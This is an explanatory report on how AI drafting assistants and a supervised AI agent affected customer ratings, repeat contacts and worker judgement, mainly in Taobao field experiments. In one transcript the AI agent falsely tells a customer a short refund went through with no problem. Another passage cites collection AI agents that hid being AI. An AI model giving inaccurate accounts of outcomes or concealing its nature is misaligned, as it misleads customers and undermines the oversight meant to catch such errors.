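# Human-in-the-Loop and Hybrid AI at Work: Effects on Customer Satisfaction and Worker Judgement

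## Ways of combining AI and people at work, and how the results are measured

A human in the loop is a person who can check, change or take over what an AI system does before a case is closed. Companies that use AI in customer service, debt collection, hiring, medicine or insurance often keep people in this position because the systems make mistakes and because regulators expect human oversight. Hybrid deployment is a wider term for any division of one job between AI and people, including sending easy cases to software and hard ones to staff. Researchers judge these arrangements mainly by whether customers are satisfied and whether the workers' own judgement stays sound.

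Researchers use "in the loop" in different ways. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, would reserve the phrase for a person who acts as a gate, meaning that the system produces no decision until that person contributes. In their terms, someone who watches a system that runs by default, and who can stop or redirect it, is "on the loop" and acts as a switch. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, use "in the loop" more broadly, applying it to staff at Taobao, Alibaba's online marketplace, who supervised an AI agent and stepped in when a chat went wrong. The distinction matters to a busy worker because a gate requires her to act on every case, while a switch lets a case go through when she is looking elsewhere.

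### One refund request in five arrangements

Suppose a customer asks an online shop for a refund because her kettle, which arrived 20 days ago, leaks. In Britain, the fault gives her legal rights that last longer than the shop's 14-day return period for unwanted goods. A hasty reader would apply the 14-day limit and refuse her.

A drafting assistant shows the worker a suggested reply beside the customer's chat, perhaps one refusing a request because it came too late. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, studied a tool of this kind at Taobao, where staff could send the suggestion with one click, edit it first or ignore it. The worker sees every case, and customers receive only the replies she sends, for which she is responsible.

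A supervised AI agent deals with the customer directly. It looks up the order, asks for a photograph and gives its answer while a worker monitors this chat and several others. She can take over on her own initiative, when monitoring software alerts her, or when the customer asks for a person. Each of these transfers from AI to a person is called an escalation. If nobody notices the mistake about the 14 days, the refusal stands. The worker may still be held responsible for it. Alibaba, for example, assigned each chat run by its AI agent to a particular worker, who remained responsible for completing the service.

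Often nobody monitors the start of the conversation. The AI greets the customer, collects the order number and passes the case to a worker, either at a fixed point or when it gets stuck. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents*, a manual for product teams, lists handing a customer service ticket to a human among an agent's ordinary actions. After the handover, the worker sees the case, can change its outcome and is responsible for her decisions, but she had no control over the earlier messages. If the AI has already told the customer that he is too late, she has to deal with his annoyance, though whoever runs the system is responsible for those messages.

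In other jobs the customer never meets the AI. It reads the order and the photographs and recommends a decision to the worker, such as refusing, but the worker decides. A radiologist looking at a scan that software has marked up is in the same position. She has the whole file, can reject the advice, and is accountable for the decision. How much of the file she reads before agreeing depends on her time and habits. In one variant, the AI does the work up to the last step. Developer documentation from OpenAI describes agents that pause before a sensitive action, such as cancelling an order, until a person approves or rejects it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), which sorts systems by the role they leave to the user, calls that person an "approver" and lists preventing meaningless approvals as an open problem.

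AI can also act alone, reading the message, applying the policy and paying or refusing without an employee seeing the case first. Someone may review a sample of old chats every week, and the firm can then correct the rule for later customers. But a customer already refused over a leaking kettle is unlikely to have her case reopened unless she complains. The firm answers for the decision because no individual worker made it.

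Engineers have long ranked ways of combining people and machines by how much they leave to the machine. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for controlling undersea equipment remotely. Baum and Laux see a weakness in ranking by degree. On one influential scale, the computer at level 5 carries out its suggestion if a person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto. These neighbouring levels can produce opposite results. If the worker is at lunch when the computer suggests a refund, the refund waits for approval at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6 once the time runs out.

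The firm is responsible to the customer in all five arrangements, at least in Britain. *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), guidance from the Competition and Markets Authority, tells businesses that they are responsible for an AI agent as they are for an employee, even if another company supplied it. Fines for breaking consumer protection law can reach 10% of worldwide turnover. The arrangements differ in who inside the firm takes the blame for a mistake, and whether that person had a real chance to prevent it.

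### How firms measure customer satisfaction

Most shops ask for a customer rating, usually from one to five, when the chat ends. They can also count repeat contacts, where a customer comes back with the same problem within a set number of days. Ni and colleagues call ratings a subjective measure of service quality and repeat contact an objective one. Repeat contact is objective in that it covers every customer and does not depend on anyone's mood, but it still needs interpreting. It misses customers who give up and buy elsewhere, and it may include those who write again only to ask when their refund will arrive. Ni and colleagues counted repeat contacts within three days and Wang and colleagues within seven, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

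Complaints are a cruder signal. They commonly indicate low satisfaction, but their absence does not necessarily imply high satisfaction, according to the international standard ISO 10004, as quoted by ANSI, the American standards institute. Many firms also ask customers how likely they are, from 0 to 10, to recommend the company. The net promoter score is the percentage who answer 9 or 10 minus the percentage who answer 0 to 6. The consultancy Bain, which promotes this score and so has an interest in the conclusion, holds that satisfaction figures do not consistently track what customers go on to do. Still, the two questions clearly differ, because a satisfaction rating concerns one conversation, while a recommendation also takes in the price, the product and any earlier dealings with the company.

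Different measures can give conflicting results for the same chat. A customer who is wrongly but quickly and politely refused a refund may give four stars, then complain when she learns she was entitled to it. A worker who grants the refund slowly may get two stars and no further contact from her. *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings* (Hong and Potteiger, 2026) tried to measure different parts of satisfaction separately, using a language model to score 8,880 support conversations for satisfaction with the agent, the outcome and the product, as well as for customer effort. The scores were highly correlated, at 0.84 to 0.94. Customers may form a single impression of the whole encounter, or the model may be unable to tell its parts apart.

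### When one customer in six responds

In the two Taobao experiments, customers rated only about 15% and 17% of chats. A mean rating then describes the people who answered, and the firm has to guess about the rest. *Scalable Online Survey Framework* (2019) gives a simple formula for the error. Let *r* be the share of customers who respond, μᵣ the mean among them, and μₙ the mean that the silent customers would have given:

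true mean − observed mean = (1 − *r*)(μₙ − μᵣ)

If 16% of customers respond and the rest would have given one star less on average, the observed mean is 0.84 stars too high.

A constant error of this size would do little harm when a firm compares two periods, because it would cancel out. It no longer cancels out when a new system changes who responds. Suppose a shop has 1,000 chats before it brings in AI and 1,000 after, and that satisfied customers would give five stars and dissatisfied ones two.

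| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied customers | 500 | 450 |
| Satisfied customers who respond | 100 | 120 |
| Dissatisfied customers | 500 | 550 |
| Dissatisfied customers who respond | 60 | 40 |
| Response rate | 16% | 16% |
| Mean of the ratings received | 3.88 | 4.25 |
| Mean if everyone had responded | 3.50 | 3.35 |

The rating the manager sees rises by more than a third of a star even though satisfaction falls, because a smaller share of unhappy customers responds. The overall response rate does not change. Both Taobao teams checked that response rates were similar with and without the AI, which is sensible but cannot rule out a change in which customers respond.

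Some evidence suggests that customers who don't leave a rating are less satisfied than those who do. In *Positivity Bias in Customer Satisfaction Ratings*, Park, Cha and Rhim (2018) examined Samsung's live chat service, where 16.2% of chats had a rating and 79.7% of those ratings were three stars or more. They trained a neural network on the rated chats and estimated that only 45.5% of the unrated ones would have scored that high. Hong and Potteiger found an average of 3.62 among the 6% of conversations with a rating and 2.91 across all conversations. Both studies estimated the missing ratings from the text of the chats. Hong and Potteiger used their own company's software, whose scores correlated at about 0.65 with the ratings that customers did give.

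### Three senses of worker judgement

Worker judgement can mean the accuracy of a worker's decisions, their freedom to depart from the AI, or the skill they keep without it. To measure accuracy, someone has to determine the right answer independently, such as an auditor who rereads refund files. To measure remaining skill, a researcher tests the worker without the AI.

Freedom is harder to assess. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) summarises the EU's AI Act as requiring that human overseers be able to interpret, override and disregard a system's output. Baum and Laux add that the person needs the capacity, information and authority to exercise that oversight. A worker who has an override button but only twenty seconds per file has very little freedom. Her approval is a nominal review, a formal step that allows no real examination of the case. Counting how often staff overrule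 the AI is not enough to measure their freedom, because the count would be low if the AI were nearly always right and also if nobody were checking its output.

A worker can easily do well on one of these three things and badly on the others. If she accepts every recommendation from a system that is right 95 times in 100, she will be 95% accurate, but she will have made no use of her freedom to decide differently, and after a year she may no longer know the refund rules.

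Automation bias, an idea from aviation research, is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without enough scrutiny. In *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996) described two kinds of error that people make when they rely on automated cues instead of searching vigilantly. They make an omission error when they miss a problem because the system gave no warning, and a commission error when they follow a wrong instruction from the system.

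*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which eighty students performed simulated flight tasks, half of them with an aid that announced events and recommended responses. On 6 of 100 events, the aid failed to announce the event. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. On six other events the aid gave wrong directions, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them, although the experimenters had told them that their instruments were always accurate and the aid was not. Across all 100 events, the students with the aid still did better, with 88.67 correct responses compared with 83.68. A tool can therefore improve average performance while introducing errors that people working alone would rarely make.

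Deskilling is the loss of the ability to do a task unaided after working with automation. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) wrote about operators of industrial plants whose work had shrunk to monitoring. She argued that physical skills deteriorate without use and that people retrieve knowledge less efficiently when they rarely need it. A formerly experienced operator may therefore be inexperienced when he has to take over, which is usually when something has gone wrong and the task is harder than normal. Bainbridge also worried that later generations would have no old skill to draw on because they would never have run the plant by hand. She drew on earlier studies and reported no new experiment. Automation bias can occur without deskilling, since even a fully competent worker can show it on her first day with a tool.

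### How studies isolate the effect of AI

The simplest design is a before-and-after comparison of a firm's ratings, using the months before and after the firm introduced the AI. If a holiday rush or a change in delivery company falls in the same period, its effect on ratings is wrongly attributed to the AI.

A randomised trial avoids this by giving the tool to workers chosen at random and withholding it from the rest. With enough workers, the two groups will be alike on average in experience, patience and everything else, including things nobody measured. Any later difference comes from the tool or from chance, and statistical tests can estimate how large a difference chance could plausibly produce. Both Taobao teams ran randomised trials and also compared how each group changed over time. For example, if ratings rise from 3.5 to 3.7 among workers with the tool and from 3.5 to 3.6 among the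 others, the estimated effect is 0.1. One Taobao trial lasted four weeks and the other 17 days, which is long enough to see ratings change but probably too short to detect a loss of skill.

Wang and colleagues studied how customers fared after an escalation, a question they could not answer by random assignment because a person usually steps in when a chat is going badly. Instead, they matched each AI-started chat to a similar chat handled entirely by a worker, using twelve characteristics of the chat, the customer and the worker. Matching makes the pairs alike only in what the company recorded. If customers in escalated chats were angrier from the outset and no record shows it, the comparison would make the AI look responsible for anger it did not cause.

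In Ni and colleagues' drafting trial, 17.9% of the workers with access to the assistant never used it. Comparing all workers who had access with all who did not gives the effect of access. Comparing users with non-users would not reliably give the effect of use, because workers choose whether to use the tool, and those who do may differ from those who don't. Researchers can instead estimate the effect of use because access was offered at random. If access raises the average rating by 0.03 stars, workers use the tool in 30% of their chats, and access matters only through use, then the effect in those chats is 0.03 divided by 0.30, or 0.1 stars. That figure applies to workers who use the tool when the firm offers it, and it may not hold for those who would have to be forced. A manager deciding whether to buy the tool needs the effect of access, while the effect of use is the better guide to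 how AI drafts change a conversation.

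## AI that drafts replies for customer service staff

A drafting assistant leaves the worker in charge of every message, because the customer sees nothing until the worker presses send. This makes it a mild way to bring AI into customer service. Three groups of researchers have measured its effects in working support departments, one at an American software company, one at a subscription food delivery business, and one at Taobao. Alibaba developed the newest of the three AI systems in 2023 and tested it in early 2024, and companies can now buy much better ones.

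### A software company's support desk

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,172 support workers at a Fortune 500 company that sells business software. The company introduced an assistant that used one of OpenAI's GPT language models to monitor chats and suggest replies in real time. The study's first draft is from April 2023, so the model dates from then or earlier. Workers got access at different times, so the researchers could compare those who had the assistant with those still waiting for it.

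On average, workers with the assistant resolved 15% more customer issues per hour. They finished each chat sooner and handled more chats per hour, but the share of chats they resolved rose only slightly. Less skilled and less experienced workers resolved about 30% more issues per hour. Workers with the assistant and two months' experience did as well as workers without it who had more than six months' experience. The most experienced and most skilled workers became a little faster, but the quality of their conversations fell slightly.

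Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the model may have learned the habits of the company's best workers and passed them on to everyone else. The chat texts offer some support for this, since weaker workers began to write more like strong ones after they started using the assistant. Workers' English also became more fluent, especially outside the United States. Strong workers had less to gain because the suggestions roughly matched what they would have written anyway.

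The best workers accepted more suggestions over time, even though the suggestions made their conversations marginally worse. This is consistent with automation bias, but it may also be a reasonable choice for busy workers, who save some effort on every chat and lose very little quality. It could hurt the company later, because if its best workers stop writing their own replies, future versions of the model will have fewer good examples of how to handle new problems.

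The gains were largest on relatively rare problems, even though a model has fewer examples of these to learn from. Workers also have little practice with rare problems, while they already know how to deal with the common ones.

Customers wrote more politely to workers who had the assistant. They also asked to speak to a supervisor less often, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues take to mean that they had fewer doubts about the worker's competence. Fewer workers quit, mainly because more of the newer ones stayed. However, Ni and colleagues, comparing these results with their own, point out that the published version of the study shows no statistically significant improvement in the resolution rate or in the net promoter score, which measures customers' willingness to recommend the company.

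When the assistant went down, the researchers could observe how workers who were used to it managed without it. Their productivity stayed higher than it had been before the assistant was introduced, which suggests they had not just been copying its suggestions. The improvement was larger among workers who had used the assistant for longer, especially those who had followed its suggestions closely.

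Workers probably learned something from the drafts. The evidence is not conclusive, because workers chose how closely to follow the suggestions, and the keenest learners may have followed them most. It also mainly covers people learning the job over several months, so it provides little information about whether experts lose skills over years.

### Faster and warmer replies at a food subscription company

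Shunyuan Zhang and Das Narayandas of Harvard Business School ran a year-long experiment with 138 workers and more than 250,000 conversations, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent*, a summary for managers. Zhang and Narayandas's *Web Appendices for Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats* show that the first workers got the assistant on 18 January 2021, almost two years before ChatGPT came out. The supplier did not update its model during the study.

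The company gave workers access on many different dates, in random order, and told them only the day before. Everyone eventually got the assistant, so the researchers could compare workers who had it only with workers who were still waiting for it. The simplest statistical method for a staggered rollout also compares workers who get the tool later with those who already have it, which makes the later group's gain look too small if the early group is still improving. Zhang and Narayandas therefore repeated the analysis with a method that predicts how each worker would have done without AI, using only data from before workers had access. The results were similar. The effect appeared at once and stayed steady, which suggests that workers needed little practice with the tool.

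Workers with the assistant replied 22% faster and sent more messages. A language model labelled whether each message conveyed empathy, gave information or offered a solution. Replies scored higher on all three with AI, and empathy rose most. The researchers checked samples of the labels and revised their instructions to the model over three rounds, but a high empathy score still means only that the model labelled a message as empathetic.

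Customers' messages also became more positive. The researchers scored the sentiment of each customer's first and last messages on a scale with a maximum of 2. With the assistant, the last message scored about 0.45 points higher, after allowing for the customer's mood at the start. When the researchers instead estimated the effect separately for each group of workers who started on the same day and averaged the results, the gain was 0.28. The improvement is therefore more certain than its size. Sentiment improved most among customers who began in a bad mood.

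How much the AI helped also depended on what the customer wanted. When someone asked to cancel a subscription, the AI helped workers find out why and offer an alternative. For example, one customer wanted to leave because of dietary restrictions, and the AI suggested a low-fat plan instead of the usual discount. Customers with repeat complaints benefited less. Workers answered them much faster and gave them more information, but offered solutions no more often than without AI. One of these customers kept receiving the wrong deliveries, and the AI could trace the problem to the opening of a new fulfilment centre. The worker offered credit, which the customer said was "not a solution".

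The Harvard Business School AI Institute writes that customer sentiment barely improved in repeat complaints. The researchers' regression results are less stark. They imply a gain of about 0.26 points for these customers, compared with 0.41 for those who wanted to cancel. The estimate for repeat complaints is imprecise, and its difference from the others could be due to chance. The fulfilment centre story is better evidence than the averages because it shows why a faster and kinder reply might not help.

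As at the software company, newer workers benefited most. Zhang and Narayandas estimated that the assistant was worth nearly five months of experience, and extrapolated that it would cut response time by about 70% for a worker on her first day. They also split the workforce at the median of 190 days in the job. Customer sentiment rose by 0.48 points among the newer half and by 0.29 among the longer-serving half, though the smaller rise could not be distinguished from no effect.

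Fast replies backfired with customers who had reached a worker only after a chatbot failed to understand them. When replies came very quickly, these customers suspected that they were still talking to a bot, and slower replies improved their mood. Workers also used slightly fewer AI suggestions after a chatbot failure, perhaps because they had lost confidence in the AI or guessed that the customer was tired of dealing with machines. Besides deliberate delay, Zhang and Narayandas suggest telling these customers that a person is handling the chat and that the AI only offers suggestions.

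Workers were more likely to copy suggestions word for word as they handled more conversations in a day, which the researchers think may be due to fatigue. The effect is small, about one percentage point after 20 conversations, but it suggests that people check drafts less carefully late in a shift.

*Impact of AI Adoption on the Sentiment of Customer Service Agents*, Zhang and Narayandas's study at a meal delivery company, found that AI improved the mood of people who worked only in chat, especially newer and weaker workers, but worsened the mood of those who also worked in other channels. The researchers think AI changed what these workers compared their jobs with, which made the rest of their work feel worse.

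### The randomised trial at Taobao

Taobao's trial is by far the largest of the three and has the cleanest design. Alibaba gave an assistant to 2,895 workers chosen at random, withheld it from 3,045 others, and compared the two groups from 23 January to 19 February 2024. All 5,940 had been in the job for less than a year, most for only four or five months. The assistant used Alibaba's Qwen language models and displayed two short texts, one identifying the customer's problem and the other proposing what to do about it. Alibaba gave it to all its workers the day after the trial ended. A few months later, Taobao began testing the supervised AI agent described in Tuck School of Business' *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle*.

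Ni and colleagues found that access to the assistant raised the average customer rating by 0.042 points, from 3.46 on a five-point scale. The share of one- and two-star ratings fell by 1.2 percentage points. Workers identified the customer's problem about three seconds sooner and finished the chat about six seconds sooner, a small saving in chats that average nearly eight minutes.

Access to the AI did not change how often customers came back with the same problem. About 38% did so within three days, and the estimated effect of access was 0.000, with a standard error of 0.002. The study covered enough chats that it would almost certainly have detected a change of even one percentage point.

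The effects were small partly because workers seldom used the assistant. Access increased the share of chats in which they used a suggestion by about 23 percentage points. Dividing the effect of access by this increase (0.042 / 0.228) gives an estimated effect of 0.184 points for using the assistant in every chat instead of none. The same calculation gives a 5.4 percentage point fall in one- and two-star ratings and still no change in repeat contacts.

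The division is valid only if access affects ratings solely through use. Ni and colleagues tested this on workers who had access but never used the assistant, for whom access should have made no difference. Those workers' ratings rose by 0.039 points relative to the control group, compared with 0.042 for everyone with access. With a standard error of 0.030, the 0.039 increase could easily be chance, and Ni and colleagues treat its lack of statistical significance as support for their method. But the test is imprecise and its best estimate is nearly as large as the main effect, so it gives little support. The evidence on speed is more reassuring, since workers who never used the assistant identified problems no faster than the control group. The time savings evidently came from using the suggestions, but it is less certain that the higher ratings did.

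Customers may well have liked how the conversations changed. Workers who used the assistant wrote a larger share of the text and did not spend less time typing. Customers uploaded about 11% fewer pictures of their problem and sent more short replies such as "okay" or "thank you".

The records also suggest how carefully workers read the drafts. They sent an unedited suggestion in 17% of chats and an edited one in only 4%. Over the four weeks, workers sent unedited suggestions steadily more often, but they did not send edited ones more often. They typically took six to eight seconds to accept or reject a suggestion, which is not necessarily careless because the text is so short.

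More worryingly, Ni and colleagues found that workers used 22.8% of the suggestions that fitted the type of problem they recorded at the end of the chat, and 19.1% of those that didn't. If workers were good at filtering out wrong diagnoses, the gap should be much wider. The check for fit was crude, because it relied on keywords and counted some vague but harmless suggestions, such as "How may I help you?", as mismatches.

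Workers did not describe their own habits very accurately either. Alibaba surveyed 834 of them five months later, and two thirds said they tended to follow the AI's suggestions at busy times, but the trial's records show that workers used suggestions less when they had more chats open.

### Did the best workers get worse?

Ni and colleagues also divided the workers into five equal groups by their average customer rating in the four weeks before the trial. The lowest-rated workers appeared to gain a great deal from the assistant and the highest-rated to lose. These are the ratings of the workers who had access:

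| Rating before the trial | Average before | Average during | Change | Share of chats using AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 2.18 | 2.98 | +0.80 | 39% |
| Second fifth | 2.88 | 3.15 | +0.26 | 25% |
| Middle fifth | 3.27 | 3.41 | +0.14 | 22% |
| Fourth fifth | 3.64 | 3.67 | +0.03 | 18% |
| Highest fifth | 4.01 | 3.85 | −0.16 | 18% |

According to the paper's estimates, using the assistant in every chat would have raised ratings by 2.14 points for the lowest-rated fifth of workers and lowered them by 1.51 points for the highest-rated fifth. Repeat contacts would have risen by 4.1 percentage points for the highest-rated fifth and stayed about the same for the others. Because the highest-rated workers used AI in only 18% of their chats, the actual increase in their repeat contacts would be less than one percentage point.

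The paper's explanation is that the assistant interrupted an efficient way of working. Taobao's workers usually handle two or three chats at once, and the best may have developed good routines for switching between chats. At full use of the assistant, the highest-rated workers spent an estimated 26% more time away from a given chat while they dealt with others. They also replied more slowly later in the conversation, when they were carrying out the solution and checking that the customer was satisfied. Almost all the extra repeat contacts came within ten minutes, which is consistent with customers losing patience and trying to reconnect.

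Brynjolfsson and colleagues had suspected that top workers relied too heavily on AI suggestions. Ni and colleagues think this is unlikely at Taobao, where the highest-rated workers used the fewest suggestions. They also found no sign that these workers handled a different mix of problems or got less accurate diagnoses from the AI. In an earlier version of their paper, they proposed that top workers spent extra time checking the suggestions. They rejected this in the later version because those workers took 6.4 seconds to decide, compared with 7.7 seconds for the lowest-rated.

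None of these checks addresses a simpler explanation, regression to the mean. A worker's average rating over four weeks depends partly on skill and partly on luck. The highest fifth includes good workers who also happened to get generous customers that month. That luck will not last, so their ratings will tend to fall the next month with or without AI, just as the ratings of the lowest fifth will tend to rise. This would produce the pattern in the table, with a large rise at the bottom, smaller rises in the middle and a fall at the top.

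A randomised trial can test whether the highest-rated workers' ratings fell only because luck had raised their earlier ratings. Luck would have affected the highest-rated workers in the control group equally, so any larger fall among those with AI would be an effect of the assistant. Ni and colleagues do not report this comparison. Their appendix gives ratings before and during the trial for each fifth of the workers with access, but not for the control group. Their regression accounts for fixed differences between workers and for changes that affected everyone on the same day, but not for changes over time within each fifth, so it would count a fall caused by luck as an effect of AI.

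The size of the estimates is another reason to doubt them. For the lowest fifth of workers, multiplying the effect of full use by the actual rate of use, 2.14 × 0.39, gives an effect of access of about 0.84 points, but these workers' ratings rose by only 0.80 points in total. If the assistant caused all of that rise, equally low-rated workers without it did not improve at all, which is hard to believe because they were newcomers whom the researchers had grouped together because of one bad month.

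By a rough calculation, the ratings of the highest-rated fifth of workers should fall by about 0.16 points without any AI, because their high starting ratings were partly luck. Workers with access had received an average of about 38 ratings each in the four weeks before the trial. Individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.8 points, so the standard error of a worker's average was about 1.8/√38, or 0.29. The gaps between the five groups suggest that workers' averages had a standard deviation of around 0.65. Luck then accounts for about (0.29/0.65)², or a fifth, of the variance between workers. The highest fifth started about 0.8 points above the average worker and should fall back by a fifth of that.

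The best workers' ratings fell by exactly that amount, 0.16 points. The assistant may still have contributed to the fall, because ratings in general rose during the trial, so the best workers lost more than 0.16 points relative to their colleagues. On the other hand, luck has a larger effect on the averages of workers with few ratings, which makes them more likely to end up in the highest or lowest group.

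The evidence on workflow has a similar weakness. Time away from the chat fell by 31% among the lowest-rated fifth of workers and rose by 26% among the highest-rated fifth, but the study did not compare either group with similarly rated workers in the control group. People who earned unusually high ratings in one month may also have been unusually attentive that month, so their time away could have risen afterwards anyway. The increase in repeat contacts is a little harder to dismiss because the study did not group workers by that measure, but a month of easy customers could both raise ratings and lower repeat contacts.

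The evidence therefore doesn't prove that the assistant made Taobao's best workers worse. Even if the assistant did, these were the best of a group with less than a year in the job, so the result would be weak evidence about veterans. The evidence that beginners gained is stronger. The software and food company studies both found gains for beginners when they compared workers by time in the job, which isn't affected by luck with customers.

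### Why a satisfied customer may still come back

All three studies found that drafting assistants made service faster and customers happier during the chat or right after it. The evidence that the assistants helped solve more problems is much weaker. The resolution rate at the software company rose slightly at most, and customers at Taobao came back as often as before. At the food company, a customer with a recurring delivery problem could get a quicker, more sympathetic answer and still receive the wrong box the following week.

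The likely reason is that such an assistant changes what workers write and how soon, but gives them no new power over refunds, sellers or warehouses. Taobao's workers often have to contact a seller or get approval before they can act, and then follow Alibaba's standard procedures to carry out the solution. The AI mainly improved the parts of the conversation that customers notice. Ni and colleagues found that workers with the assistant wrote more relative to their customers while identifying the problem and while confirming that all was well, but this ratio did not change while they were resolving the case.

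Prompt, kind replies can also raise the average rating without changing the repeat contact rate, because customers may rate a chat before they know whether their problem has been solved. Suppose the customer with the leaking kettle asks for her refund, and a worker using AI drafts replies promptly and kindly that it is on its way. She gives the chat five stars as soon as it ends. If the seller then refuses to pay, she will contact customer service again within three days, as she would have if the worker had written the same promise slowly and without AI.

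A well-written draft could also hide a mistake. A customer who gets a polite but wrong refusal may believe it and never write again, in which case neither her rating nor the repeat contact rate would show the error.

Newer models may make fewer mistakes of this kind, and their diagnoses are probably better than the ones Taobao's workers saw in early 2024. But a more accurate diagnosis will not reduce repeat contacts much if the worker still has to wait for a seller who won't pay. Firms that want fewer repeat contacts will also have to let workers settle more cases themselves, or fix the causes of the complaints.

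## An AI agent that answers customers under human supervision at Taobao

In May 2024, a few months after testing its drafting assistant, Alibaba introduced a supervised AI agent at Taobao. Customers see whatever the agent writes, including its mistakes. Wang and colleagues studied the agent in a randomised experiment in August 2024. AI has improved a great deal since then, so their figures on how often the agent needed help are out of date, but their evidence on how customers and supervisors reacted when it failed should stay relevant for longer.

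### How Taobao divided the work

Software labelled each incoming chat as eligible or ineligible for the AI. Eligible chats were about standard problems that the AI could in principle solve by following Alibaba's written procedures. Ineligible chats went to a worker. More than half of the AI's chats were about payments, such as an order that would not go through, although payments accounted for only about 7% of Taobao's chats. Nearly half of all chats were about after-sales problems, and very few of those were eligible.

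The AI used the customer's order and earlier chats to identify the problem, asked questions, and followed the same procedures as a human worker. During the chat, one monitoring program checked for signs that the customer was frustrated or doubted who was answering. Another checked for requests beyond the AI's abilities, which could arise when a customer changed the subject. If either program detected a problem, it transferred the chat to the worker responsible. Workers could also follow the AI's chats on a separate screen and take over at any time. A worker who took over had to finish the chat herself.

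In one transcript, a customer had paid 653 for a product but was refunded only 598. The AI replied that the refund had gone through and there was no problem. The worker who took over found that the customer had not claimed back a service fee, and she refunded the rest.

Taobao's customer service workers are gig workers who earn a set amount per chat. Alibaba multiplied this pay by a quality bonus for chats that the AI could not handle, but paid by volume alone for chats that were eligible for the AI. Workers who took over a chat from the AI therefore earned no more for handling it well.

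### Lower ratings for the AI's chats, higher ratings for the rest

Alibaba randomly assigned 302 workers to supervise the AI alongside their ordinary chats, while 345 others handled every chat themselves. The two groups handled 680,676 chats in August, of which 5.8% were eligible. The AI ran from 15 to 31 August, and the first two weeks served as a baseline.

Compared with the control group, the average rating on the five-point scale fell by 0.412 points in eligible chats and rose by 0.091 points in the remaining chats, which the supervisors handled without the AI. Across all chats, it rose by an estimated 0.055 points, which could be due to chance.

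Service became faster, with chats about 3% shorter overall and 15% shorter among those eligible for the AI. The paper gives the second figure as 16.8% because it treats changes in log duration as percentage changes, an approximation that is inaccurate for large changes.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the AI had little effect on repeat contacts. This is clearly true across all chats but less certain for eligible chats, where repeat contacts rose by an estimated 2.3 percentage points (standard error 1.5). When the researchers analysed the data by hour instead of by day, the estimate was 2.5 points and statistically significant. The AI may therefore have left slightly more problems unsolved.

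The overall rating barely moved because so few chats were eligible. Weighting each effect by its share of the volume gives

0.058 × (−0.412) + 0.942 × 0.091 = −0.024 + 0.086 = +0.062

This is close to the reported +0.055. The two figures need not match exactly, because the researchers averaged ratings by worker and day, and most customers left no rating.

A manager might ask how many chats the AI could take before the average rating began to fall. If both effects stayed the same, the gain would disappear when

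eligible share × 0.412 = (1 − eligible share) × 0.091

which gives a share of 0.091 / 0.503, or about 18%.

This figure is only an illustration. Both effects are uncertain, and the break-even share ranges from about 4% to 45% between the least and most favourable ends of their 95% confidence intervals. The effects would also probably change as the AI's share grew. Alibaba started with standard problems, so expanding the AI's share would mean giving it harder ones, unless the company also installed a better model. Supervisors might have more time for their own customers if the AI took more chats, or less if they had to keep stepping in.

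It is also unclear why ratings rose in chats the AI took no part in. Wang and colleagues argue that the AI freed workers to concentrate on their other customers. Workers with the AI did switch away from those customers slightly less often and spent about six seconds less per chat attending to someone else, but this is a small change given that the average time away was 213 seconds.

The AI cannot have freed much time either. A worker handled a little over 40 chats a day. Only two or three were eligible for the AI, and it finished about one of those without help. It would be surprising if this raised ratings for the other 40 by nearly a tenth of a star. The hourly analysis gives a smaller gain of 0.058, which is perhaps more believable.

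The pay scheme may also explain the difference between the groups. Supervisors earned a quality bonus only on the chats they handled without the AI, which gave them a reason to favour those customers. The paper does not make clear whether Alibaba applied the same rule to the control group. If it did, pay cannot explain the difference. But if control workers still earned the bonus on every chat, the experiment tested the AI and a change in pay together.

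### Most of the loss came from chats that no worker entered

In 65% of the AI's chats, a person took over. Wang and colleagues divided the AI's chats into four groups by how they ended and compared each group with similar chats that control workers had handled from the start. The table shows the differences, with durations converted to true percentages.

| How the chat ended | Share of AI chats | Rating | Duration | Repeat contacts |
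|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software escalated a technical problem | 44.1% | −0.01 | +21% | +0.4 points |
| Software escalated an emotional problem | 8.6% | −0.93 | +50% | +6.0 points |
| Worker chose to take over | 12.3% | −0.52 | +10% | −3.2 points |
| No escalation | 35.0% | −0.86 | −48% | −0.6 points |

Supervision worked well for technical problems. Customers gave the same ratings as those served entirely by a person, and they came back no more often. The chats took longer, by 19% in the paper's figures and 21% after conversion, presumably because the AI had spent time on them before the worker joined.

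When the software detected frustration, the rating fell by 0.928 points and more customers returned with the same problem. When workers stepped in on their own initiative, the rating fell by 0.524 points. The difference of 0.40 points has a standard error of roughly 0.26, so it could be due to chance. Repeat contacts appeared to fall in these chats, but the evidence for that is weak.

Angry customers, the paper's main focus, account for less than a fifth of the total loss in ratings. Multiplying each group's rating change by its share of chats gives an average fall of about 0.45 points, close to the 0.412 in the randomised comparison. Chats with no escalation account for 0.30 points of that fall, or two thirds, so most of it would have remained even if supervisors had won back every angry customer.

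These disappointed customers did not sound frustrated enough for the software to flag them, and no supervisor stepped in. They also contacted Taobao again no more often than other customers, so Wang and colleagues attribute the lower ratings to the AI's style of communication. That is plausible, but some customers may have given up without getting what they wanted, and others may have given lower ratings simply because they suspected a machine was answering.

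Making the AI sound warmer would not necessarily help. *Artificial Intelligence, Emotional Labor, and Service Operations* describes two field experiments in loan collection, where AI agents displayed the required emotions more accurately than human staff did. The agents did not reveal that they were AI. Their greater accuracy did not always improve the financial results.

### What the matched comparisons leave out

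Alibaba randomly assigned workers to the AI but did not randomly assign chats to the four outcomes, so these comparisons depend on how well Wang and colleagues matched the chats. They had a language model score the sentiment and urgency of each customer's first message, which helped them avoid matching calm customers with furious ones.

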